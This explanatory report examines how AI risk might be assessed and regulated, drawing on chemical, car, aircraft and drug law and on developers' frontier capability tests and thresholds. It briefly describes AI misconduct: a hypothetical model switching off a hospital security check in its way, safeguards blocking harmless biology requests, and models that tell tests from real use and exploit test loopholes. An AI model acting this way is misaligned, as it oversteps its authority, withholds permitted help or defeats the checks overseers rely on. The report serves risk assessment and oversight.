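EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, explains that a manufacturer or importer who registers a substance must give the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) data on its risks. The supplier must also tell its customers how to use the substance safely. For hazardous substances registered at ten tonnes a year or more, this information can include an exposure scenario, which the supplier attaches to the safety data sheet. ECHA's *About Exposure Scenarios* describes this as a summary of the supplier's safety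 assessment, with the measures that keep the exposure of workers, consumers and the environment under control.

Take an imaginary solvent for cleaning metal. The supplier's scenario covers dipping parts into a closed tank, with an extractor fan running, for up to four hours a day. A workshop that works this way records that the scenario covers its use and does not have to repeat the supplier's assessment. Another workshop sprays the solvent by hand in an open room, where its staff breathe in much more of it. That workshop has 12 months to do one of four things:

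- adopt the conditions in the scenario;
- ask the supplier to cover spraying as well;
- prepare its own chemical safety report;
- change its supplier, its solvent or its process.

The part of the law on *Downstream Users* (2011) gives the workshop the right to tell the supplier in writing how it uses the product, in enough detail for an assessment. The supplier must then assess that use within a month or before the next delivery, whichever is later. If the supplier can't support spraying because of the danger to health or the environment, it must give its reasons in writing to the workshop and ECHA. If it keeps supplying the workshop, it must also include those reasons in the safety information.

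A workshop that sprays anyway generally has to write its own report. ECHA's *Preparing a downstream user chemical safety report (DU CSR)* suggests this option for companies that want to keep a use secret, believe they can control a use the supplier advises against, or have a supplier who is unwilling to help. The company must notify ECHA but does not have to submit the report, according to *Downstream Users* by HSA, the Irish regulator. The law exempts some users, including those who use less than one tonne of the substance a year, those whose mixtures contain very little of it, and researchers who control the risks adequately. Users below the one-tonne limit must still consider their uses of the substance and apply suitable precautions, and all employers must assess the risks in their own workplaces.

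A similar law for AI would require the developer to publish a list of the uses it had assessed and the conditions for each. One entry might cover summarising typed English medical letters for a doctor who has the original on the same screen. A firm that wanted to summarise handwritten letters, or to show the summaries directly to patients, could ask the developer to assess that use or assess it itself. If the developer refused on safety grounds, it would have to give the firm its reasons in writing.

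The comparison with chemicals fails in several ways. A model behaves differently under different instructions, and its developer may replace it within months, whereas a solvent is equally toxic in every workshop and doesn't change between deliveries. An inspector can measure the vapour in a room but not how much a doctor relies on a summary. The one-tonne exemption makes sense because small amounts of a chemical usually do limited harm, but one wrong summary can kill a patient even in a small clinic. A developer with thousands of customers also couldn't assess each new use within a month, especially when a customer can create a new use by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

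REACH does not work perfectly for chemicals either. ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers* (2018) reported on 898 inspections in 29 countries. Companies had systems for passing on safety information, but the information was often poor, and 18% of the companies broke at least one of the rules that inspectors checked. Over two-thirds of the enforcement measures were spoken or written advice, and 4% were fines. Textination's *ECHA* covers another inspection project, in which 18% of the safety data sheets lacked legally required exposure scenarios. AI developers would have to describe uses that are much harder to define, so without firm enforcement their documents would probably be no better.

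### Car parts, modified aircraft and generic drugs

Under ISO 26262, a supplier that analyses a car part without knowing which vehicle it will go into writes down its assumptions about the vehicle. It might assume that the car's computer will cut the power if an electric motor overheats, then design and test the motor on that basis. The car maker has to check that the assumption holds in its own design. If it doesn't, the engineers must change something or redo the analysis.

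An AI developer could state its assumptions of use, such as "a doctor reads the original letter before prescribing". A car maker can check a supplier's assumptions because it has the drawings and safety engineers, but a clinic may have no staff to find out whether its doctors really open the letters. The developer would also struggle to list every assumption its tests depend on, because it doesn't fully understand why the model gives the answers it does.

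Aviation and medicine put more of the work on whoever changes a product. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants to add fuel-saving winglets to a certified aircraft. The company needs a supplemental certificate, which requires testing how the winglets affect the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter requirements, while a fundamental redesign may need a completely new certificate. The maker of a generic drug has to show that its product is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength, but doesn't have to repeat all the original trials.

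Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that modifies a model could similarly have to show that it still meets the original's safety benchmarks. This is sensible because the original developer cannot test every later change. But the winglet company and the generic manufacturer start from a product that a regulator has examined in detail, and regulators do not examine general-purpose models that thoroughly. Chemists can also establish that two tablets contain the same drug, whereas two models with the same benchmark scores can still differ on the one kind of letter that matters to a clinic. Finally, many more people can modify a model than can redesign an aircraft, because an individual can retrain a model on a rented computer.

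Williams and colleagues also describe a simpler rule from European food law. Every food business must be able to name the company that supplied a product and the company that bought it, so regulators can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. In 2024, about one in six US hospitals didn't know who had developed their predictive models, and a similar rule would have let them find out. Because a hosted model can change overnight, unlike a batch of food, an AI record would also need the model's version and the dates of use.

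### Is safety a property of the model at all?

Giving the developer the main burden may seem misguided if safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case in *AI safety is not a model property*, using phishing as an example. A phishing email may only ask someone to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is on the linked web page, which is never shown to the model. The developer could not stop the model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary business emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

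They are right about phishing, and the argument extends to much other misuse. But they limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they accept that studying models is a sensible way to understand the harm from relying too much on flawed medical or legal advice, which is the kind of problem the clinic has. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures suit the model and others suit the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help.

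Even when safety depends on the context, the developer may control that context. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying model but differ in their risk of misuse, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But Anthropic built Fable's safeguards and decided who could have Mythos, and the clinic could have done neither.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals also leave much work to developers. They want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about a person's intentions than a single request. For most leading models, the developer is one of the main hosts.

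### Developers judging their own products

A developer that does most of the testing also produces most of the evidence about its own product, and it has money at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an incentive for developers to avoid finding dangers. If a developer builds a good test of whether its model can help hackers, it may discover a danger that it can't remove, and then have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

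This is a good reason for someone else to check the tests, but not for the clinic to run them. Drug companies run trials of their own medicines, and a regulator reviews the results before deciding whether to allow sales. Sharkey recommends a similar system for AI, with review before release and lawsuits afterwards. She quotes the US Supreme Court's observation that the Food and Drug Administration had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers had better access to information about their own products. The threat of a lawsuit gives manufacturers a reason to keep looking for hazards after a sale.

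Liability can also discourage testing if a company is liable only for dangers it knew about. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, partly addresses this problem. Under the bill, a developer could not blame a later modification for the harm if it "knew or should have known" that its release would make the modification possible, so choosing not to test for a foreseeable danger would be no defence.

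### The cost to smaller companies

Heavy duties could strengthen the few companies that already dominate the market. Suppose a thorough test for one hazard takes 25,000 hours at $100 an hour, or $2.5 million. That is 1% of the budget for a model that costs $250 million to develop, but half for one that costs $5 million, and a full assessment covers many hazards. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* acknowledges that liability would create new barriers to entry, but cites scholars who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies regardless. If those scholars are wrong, the barriers could keep out companies that would otherwise have competed.

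Someone has to assess the risk, and most downstream companies are even smaller than the small developers. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can fall disproportionately on small firms, but they consider foundation model developers a sensible place to start because these companies generally have the resources to take effective measures. Regulators could also match the duties to a model's abilities, so that a small developer with a modest model would not need a large team of biological weapons specialists.

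A stronger objection is that this burden could harm downstream firms. If a developer is held responsible for everything its customers do, it may forbid them to modify the model, or it may keep their chat logs for long periods. Williams and colleagues warn that this could hold back innovation, threaten privacy and entrench the developers' power. A developer with enough bargaining power could also accept a legal duty and then use its contract to make the downstream firm pay. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes a duty to correct unlawful outcomes quickly, which developers could not pass on to deployers or users by contract.

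### When the developer has published the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much of the control that justified placing the burden on it. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties they consider for developers would be impractical for open models. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* would place liability first on the deployer who adapts an open model for a particular purpose. This follows the economist's rule, because the deployer chose the purpose and can still change the product.

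A developer that releases open weights knows it can't undo the release, and it has full control of the model until then. Because later modification can change the risk, the developer can first remove the safeguards itself, train the model further as a determined user might, and test the result. It can also leave a safety margin for improvements that others will make. The assessment before release has to be more thorough for open weights than for closed ones, because the developer can't correct a bad decision afterwards.

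After release, the burden should shift to whoever controls each part of the model's use. A company that hosts the open model for others can monitor misuse and repair its own copy. A software firm that retrains the model on medical letters should test what the retraining changed, and a clinic that runs the weights on its own machines becomes responsible for installing corrections. The original developer can still publish warnings and improved versions, but it cannot find out which clinics are running the old one.

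## How does a developer assess a model whose uses are not yet known?

A developer that does not know what products its customers will build can still identify the worst things its model might make possible and test whether the model is capable of them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of this approach. Its safety and security chapter offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission considers the chapter relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter covers what the Act calls systemic risks, which come from the abilities of the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through the products that contain those models.

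Before release, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also runs quicker tests during development, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computing power, to find dangerous abilities well before launch.

### Listing the risks

Every developer that signs the Code has to assess four risks, whatever it expects customers to do with the model:

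- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.

The developer has to search for any other risks. Samwald and colleagues suggest starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights, and drawing on past incidents, near misses and similar models. The developer then looks for possible causes in what the model can do, what it tends to do and the circumstances of its use. Those circumstances include the tools a product gives the model, the number of people using it, and how many malicious people have the skill and motive to misuse it.

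The developer combines the causes to list foreseeable uses and misuses. Suppose a new model can find flaws in software, tends to keep going when something blocks it, and will probably be used in products connected to hospital networks. A criminal might use it to break into a hospital's record system and demand a ransom. A hospital's own technicians might ask it to repair the same system, and the model might switch off a security check that was in its way. The developer writes out cases like these as scenarios. Under the Code, the developer decides how many scenarios it needs and how detailed they should be, so a team that thinks only about criminals could miss the technicians' case.

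A scenario gives the testers specific questions. For the ransom attack, they need to know whether the model can find the flaw, write a program that exploits it and move through the network unnoticed. Testing the model can't show how many criminal groups would try this, or how quickly hospitals install security updates. Under the Code, developers should address those questions by reviewing research and incident databases, making forecasts, and interviewing experts and people the model could affect.

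The developer starts with a catastrophe and works back to the abilities that would make it possible, but it can't say how often the catastrophe would happen. An assessment of the clinic's letter tool can instead start from the tool's intended purpose, with a doctor using it for a letter, and work out what could go wrong and how often.

### Getting the model to show its full ability

A low test score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities so that the test measures everything people are likely to get the model to do after release.

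Safeguards can hide a model's abilities during testing. A model that refuses questions about dangerous viruses will do badly in a virology test, but someone who bypasses the refusals may get much better answers. Developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards. Anthropic describes this in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it published with the models in September 2026 to explain their tests, limits and safeguards. Refusals would have lowered several biology scores, so Anthropic took those scores from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version sometimes refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

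The tests should also include tools that a downstream product may add. A software firm can connect a model to a search engine, a scientific database or a program that runs code, and the developer won't be there to repeat its tests. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to consider the computing power available when the model runs and, as far as they can foresee it, the software around the model. In Anthropic's biology exercises, participants generally had a version of the model with web search, research tools and extra time to reason.

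Small improvements from tools can add up over a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model completes each one correctly 90% of the time without a search engine and 97% of the time with one. If errors are independent and any error ruins the result, the chance of finishing is

without search: 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35%

with search: 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

A test without the search engine would measure less than half the ability that a product could have. A test that allows only one attempt also understates ability. If a model writes a working attack program in 5% of tries, 50 tries give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Repeated attempts matter a great deal in hacking, where a computer can check each one in seconds, but less in biology, where an attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

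Developers use several kinds of test because each measures something different. Question sets are a cheap way to test a model's knowledge, and practical tasks test whether it can apply that knowledge. Uplift studies compare how well people do with and without the model, which measures the risk more directly but costs much more. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, because a fixed list of tasks will mostly reveal abilities that its writers expected.

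### Thresholds and a margin for error

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or hold back the release. Samwald and colleagues call these levels "systemic risk tiers". For each of the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

The Code also calls for an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it allows a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. This is realistic, because nobody knows how many people would try to make a biological weapon with a given model. But nobody can check "moderate" against experience or work out what two moderate risks add up to. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it depends only on what the model can do. The developer still has to justify why a model that reaches the threshold would be acceptable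 with the planned safeguards in place.

The developer must also leave a safety margin, because testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, the model may improve after the assessment, or someone may get around the safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer considers a score of 60 on some test dangerous. Better elicitation has raised its earlier models' scores by up to ten points after release, and it expects planned upgrades to add another five. It should then act at 45, because a model with that score could reach 60 after release.

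A developer that finds the risk unacceptable can delay the release, restrict who may use the model, or add safeguards and assess it again. It can also widen access in stages, starting with customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

### Writing it down and watching what happens

The developer sends its assessment to the EU's AI Office in a document called a Model Report. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. It includes the test results, how the testers elicited them, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Readers can use the examples to see whether a test was harder or easier than its name suggests.

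The most useful part of the report for downstream users may be the explanation of the developer's assumptions about how people would use the model and build it into products. A software firm could compare those assumptions with its own plans. But the firm may never see them, because the Code requires developers to publish only a summary of the report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

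After release, the developer collects complaints and incident reports, pays people who find faults and watches public forums for signs of misuse. If it runs products on its own model, it must also monitor the model in those products. It must update the report when the model, its tools or its uses change substantially, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. Much of this still depends on customers reporting the errors they notice.

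Monitoring can also show that safeguards are too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping harmless requests. The company continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve both medicine and weapons. A developer that loosens safeguards has to check that they still block the requests it was worried about.

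### How Anthropic judged the biology risk in autumn 2026

Anthropic's decisions about its autumn models show how these steps work when the evidence is unclear. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy and its framework for meeting the EU Code use the same two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

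In the September system card, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reached CB-1. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 because it had treated less capable models the same way. It therefore applied protections that included automatic filters, controls on who could bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. These protections made it less important to determine whether the model had actually reached CB-1.

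CB-2 was the harder decision. The main exercises with people gave mixed results:

| Exercise | What the participants did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4 | The biologists' median rating was 2; one chemist gave 0 and two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert |
| Defence exercise | Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus | Specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best team of non-specialists beat one specialist team on every measure |
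| Attempt by Anthropic's science fellows | Tried to design a new or enhanced agent that could cause mass harm | The plans were only marginally feasible |

The defence exercise tested whether a model could substitute for specialist knowledge, without asking anyone to plan an attack. Its result is the most worrying of the three. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But defending a crop from a fungus differs from building a weapon, and five teams are too few to show how large the specialists' advantage is.

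Anthropic also used automated tests. In one, the model had to predict and design the behaviour of RNA sequences. The test's developers had 57 people attempt it for comparison. Other tests measured whether the model could plan how to obtain a virus, and whether it could design DNA that would get past the checks suppliers use to spot dangerous orders.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. In red-teaming, some of the doses it gave turned out to be guesses. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. The company nevertheless kept the previous model's wider restrictions on biological research because Mythos 5.1 was so capable in the field. These restrictions provide a safety margin in case the company misjudged the threshold.

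Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2 had not improved. Anthropic again treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 and applied the same wider restrictions.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from its system card. Sixteen people attempted a task about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 thought it would have been impossible to finish in 16 hours without the model. Fourteen of 16 thought the same about a task on rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated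 how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, too, had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The lack of such a number is a serious weakness in the method. The definition of CB-2 refers to replacing world-class specialists, while the tests measure days saved, scores out of ten and participants' opinions. If the next model saved 30 days, an outsider could not predict Anthropic's decision. Anthropic has good reasons to combine different kinds of evidence, because any single score could mislead, but a threshold without a number also makes it easier to explain away an inconvenient result.

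### A threshold of two

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is easier to quantify, covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in sensitive fields, including AI itself. In the September card, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and the model was nowhere near replacing the company's senior researchers.

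METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September and concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. By the time of the release, METR had finished a broader study of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the study estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

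If METR and Anthropic were measuring the same thing, Mowshowitz has the better argument. An estimate of 1.9 is just below the limit of 2, but a range that extends to 3 leaves no margin for error. The comparison is less clear if METR measured how much faster people worked and Anthropic measured how much faster its models improved, because faster work on one task can leave researchers waiting for another to finish.

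A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a broader assessment covering all its models, includes updated thresholds for new weapons and automated AI research. *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in an earlier Claude system card, describes a wider change in February, when a new version of Anthropic's policy put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on the overall level of risk. This may improve judgements, because a model just below a threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. But it also makes the policy harder to enforce, because a company can dispute an overall judgement for much longer than it can dispute whether a threshold was crossed. The EU Code requires developers to record how and why they change their frameworks, so the AI Office can at least see when a threshold has moved.

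### How OpenAI and Google do it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use the same basic method. The table compares Anthropic's thresholds of September 2026 with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First biology threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons | Meaningful help for people with basic relevant training to make known weapons | Help for groups with low or medium resources that could lead to severe harm |
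| Higher biology threshold | Can replace scarce world-class experts | Helps experts create a dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | None |
| Other main thresholds | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
| Response | Safeguards to match the threshold | Safeguards before release, and at the higher level during development too | A reasoned safety case before release |

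Anthropic and OpenAI set their first biology threshold in almost the same place. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to the resources of people who might do harm, rather than their training, so a model could reach one company's threshold and not another's. Google DeepMind also sets earlier alert levels, meant to give it time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold. The safety margin in the EU Code has the same purpose.

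The developers' frameworks differ most clearly on manipulation. Google DeepMind's had a threshold for it, while OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies. A developer that signs the EU Code must assess harmful manipulation even if its own framework does not cover it.

OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The argument is that a company's restraint achieves little when users can get the same help elsewhere. That can be true of a single model, but if every developer reasoned this way, they would all lower their standards to match the least careful one.

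### Who inside the company decides

A developer's head of product may know a model well but has strong reasons to release it on time. Samwald and colleagues therefore divide responsibility for systemic risk among people with different jobs. The executives who run research and products must manage the risks and respond to serious incidents. Another senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not be in charge of research or products. A committee of the board oversees both. Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, check whether the process works and report to the board.

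In the biology example, the head of research would be responsible for making sure the model had suitable safeguards. The risk officer's staff could run the tests and object if the conclusions went beyond the results. The board committee would ask how the company had resolved the disagreement, and the auditors would check that the testers had used the version described in the report. This division is the Code's suggested way of meeting the requirement, and smaller companies can use a simpler one.

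Under the Code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Testers need computing power because thorough elicitation can take many runs of an expensive model, and they compete for the same chips as the people training its successor. The Code's signs of a healthy attitude to risk include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and protection from retaliation for those who report problems to the authorities.

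These arrangements do not give the risk officer a veto. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, but the company's leadership made the final decision, overseen by a board committee. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. A model may find gaps that tired employees miss, but it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer in judging whether models like it can be trusted.

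### Wrong and biased summaries

The clinic's main worry, that a summary will leave out an allergy, is only a small part of this procedure. Samwald and colleagues list invented facts, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the tendencies that could contribute to a systemic risk, but these tendencies are not among the four risks that every developer must assess.

A developer could still add these risks, because it has to consider public health and discrimination. A fault shared by thousands of products would also fit the part of the definition of systemic risk about harm that spreads widely. But a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and older, weaker models also leave out allergies, so a developer could reasonably argue for excluding the problem.

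The method also produces the wrong kind of evidence. Elicitation measures the best a model can do, since an attacker may need only one success in 50 tries. A clinic needs to know how often the model fails on an ordinary letter with ordinary instructions. A model that notices the allergy in 999 letters out of 1,000 clearly has the ability, but missing it in the remaining letter could hurt somebody.

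The same finding can lower concern about one use of a model and raise concern about another. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1's tendency to make mistakes that only experts catch as a reason to think it less useful for developing new weapons. Its reviewers also found that users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. These weaknesses may have been more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the one customers use. Even so, the same confident guessing that might hinder someone making a weapon could lead a doctor with little time for each patient to prescribe the wrong dose.

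The Code's treatment of similar models has the same limitation. A developer has fewer duties for a new model if it scores no higher than an accepted one on relevant tests and nothing else suggests that the risk is greater. A lower virology score is some evidence that a model is safer to release, but if the new model scored lower at reading medical letters, the clinic would have a reason to stay with the old version.

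Developers test for some everyday harms outside this procedure. The card for Opus 5.5 covers child safety, mental health, bias and political even-handedness, among other things. In its summary, Anthropic compares most of these results with those of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and describes the results on child safety and mental health as comparable. A customer could use these comparisons to spot a sudden decline, but not to establish that either model is good enough for a particular job.

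Catastrophic risks deserve priority, because a biological attack could kill far more people than a tool that summarises letters badly. But developers know some common uses of their models, and summarising documents is one of the most frequent. They could also assess the model for each of these uses. For summarising, they could test it with realistic letters and ordinary instructions, and set a limit on serious omissions before seeing the results.

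## How well do model tests predict real-world risk?

Pre-release tests give a fair idea of what a model can do but a poor idea of how much harm it will cause. Harm also depends on how many people use the model, what they want from it and what protects their potential victims, none of which the tests measure. Even the model's own behaviour is difficult to predict. When OpenAI forecast how often its models would misbehave after release, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but one was out by a factor of 21.

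### What researchers have reviewed

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI risk assessment methods apply to large language or multimodal models, or how many of those anyone has tried in practice. The closest reviews suggest that both numbers are small. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023) compared 16 frameworks that organisations were using, but its search took place in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. *AI Risk* (2026) covers 81 texts on what people mean by AI risk. Going by their titles, none is mainly about large language models, and two are about image or speech generators. A preprint on evaluating models for extreme risks covers general-purpose models, but the reviewers had to add it by hand.

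Healthcare has better figures on practical trials, although they count studies of models, not of risk-assessment methods. *Large language models in healthcare* covers 78 studies, of which 69 used benchmarks or simulations and only nine reported on real clinical use. Five checked results separately for groups of patients chosen in advance.

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found no fully validated, systematic way to assess how severe and how likely the harms of general-purpose AI are. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) reported that hardly anyone had applied established engineering methods for assessing risk to these models. In 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues) still listed the link between test results and real-world effects as a problem on which researchers had no consensus.

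No one can give a general figure for how inaccurately tests predict real-world risk. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviewed studies of safety evaluation failures published between 2018 and June 2026. The studies used such different benchmarks, judges and assumptions about attackers that the review could not combine their results into one meaningful estimate.

### How much fraud would a new model add?

An invented example shows what a test contributes to a risk estimate. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to talk a bank's customers into sending them money. Of these attempts, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim €2,000. A new model then helps the criminals write more convincing messages, which raises the success rate to 1.5%.

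added loss per year = attempts × rise in success rate × loss per success

10,000 × 0.005 × €2,000 = €100,000

The assessor is unlikely to know any of these numbers exactly. The rise could be as small as 0.2 percentage points or as large as 2, and there could be 50,000 attempts instead of 10,000:

| Assumption | Attempts a year | Rise in success rate | Added loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 10,000 | 0.5 points | €100,000 |
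| Small rise | 10,000 | 0.2 points | €40,000 |
| Large rise | 10,000 | 2 points | €400,000 |
| More attempts | 50,000 | 0.5 points | €500,000 |
| Large rise and more attempts | 50,000 | 2 points | €2,000,000 |

The highest result is 50 times the lowest. A test of the model can help estimate only the rise in the success rate. Even if a test showed that the rise was exactly half a percentage point, the added loss could still be anywhere from €100,000 to €500,000, because the test can't show how many attempts criminals will make. It also can't show how much each victim will lose.

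The formula assumes that criminals would make the same number of attempts without the model. But a model that writes messages for almost nothing could itself be the reason for the increase from 10,000 to 50,000. In that case, all the successes among the extra attempts count as added harm:

with the model: 50,000 × 1.5% = 750 successes

without the model: 10,000 × 1% = 100 successes

added loss: 650 × €2,000 = €1.3 million

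This is more than double the €500,000 in the table. Most of the increase comes from the number of messages rather than their quality, so a developer that tested only how persuasive the model was would miss that larger part.

The choice of baseline also matters. Ziosi and colleagues explain that many developers estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Suppose five releases in a row each raise the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 2%. Each developer could correctly report that its model added only €40,000 to the yearly losses from 10,000 attempts, but after the fifth release those losses would be €200,000 higher than before the first.

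### Does the benchmark measure the right thing?

The assessor still needs a test that can estimate the rise in the success rate. One candidate is MakeMePay, an OpenAI benchmark in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists it as an example of a test for harmful manipulation. But nobody can convert a MakeMePay score into a number of successful frauds unless bank customers react to the messages as the second AI does.

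Researchers call this a question of validity. A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures, and it has external validity if its results hold outside the test. Vanschoren's list for manipulation also includes TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. A model could do well on both and still be very good at manipulation, such as rushing a worried pensioner into a bank transfer, even if they are good tests of truthfulness and hate speech.

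The evidence on loss of control has a similar weakness. Vanschoren cites METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI agent can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A longer horizon means the agent can do more on its own, which matters if it gets out of control. But the time horizon doesn't measure whether the agent would stop when told to.

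There are plenty of tests, but their coverage is uneven. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many target very specific problems, and many contain model-written questions, which can be unreliable. According to the study, cybersecurity tests are quite mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. This is partly for historical reasons, as most of the narrow tests of specific risks examined in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) had been research tools, and only a few were meant to assess a model's behaviour in the real world.

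A good benchmark can also become less useful over time. Bengio and colleagues note that once many models score close to the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them. Developers can also train or tune a model to do well on published questions. Vanschoren recommends updating benchmarks about every six months, and some questions in AILuminate, one of the suites in the study, are private. These measures make scores harder to inflate, but they don't make a test that sends scam messages to an AI a better measure of how bank customers would respond.

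Vanschoren proposes saving money by running cheap tests on every model and expensive safety tests only on those that are very capable or meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis. This makes sense for a specialised model, but the developer of a general-purpose model can expect somebody to use it in medicine even if the developer didn't intend that.

### Did the testers get the model's best performance?

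Developers try to bring out a model's full ability during testing, but they can't be sure they have succeeded. Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small differences in the wording of the instructions can also change test results.

In the fraud example, one team might spend an afternoon on the instructions and measure a rise of 0.2 points, while another might spend a month and measure a rise of 2 points. Their estimates of the added loss would differ by a factor of ten, even though both teams had tested the same model.

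Red-teaming is more flexible than a fixed set of questions, but it has the same problem. According to Bengio and colleagues, the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it tries and which tools the model can use. They also caution that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low.

### Testing on real conversations

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from ordinary use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that behaves well because a situation looks like a test may not behave well with a customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as an observer effect, in which testing changes the result.

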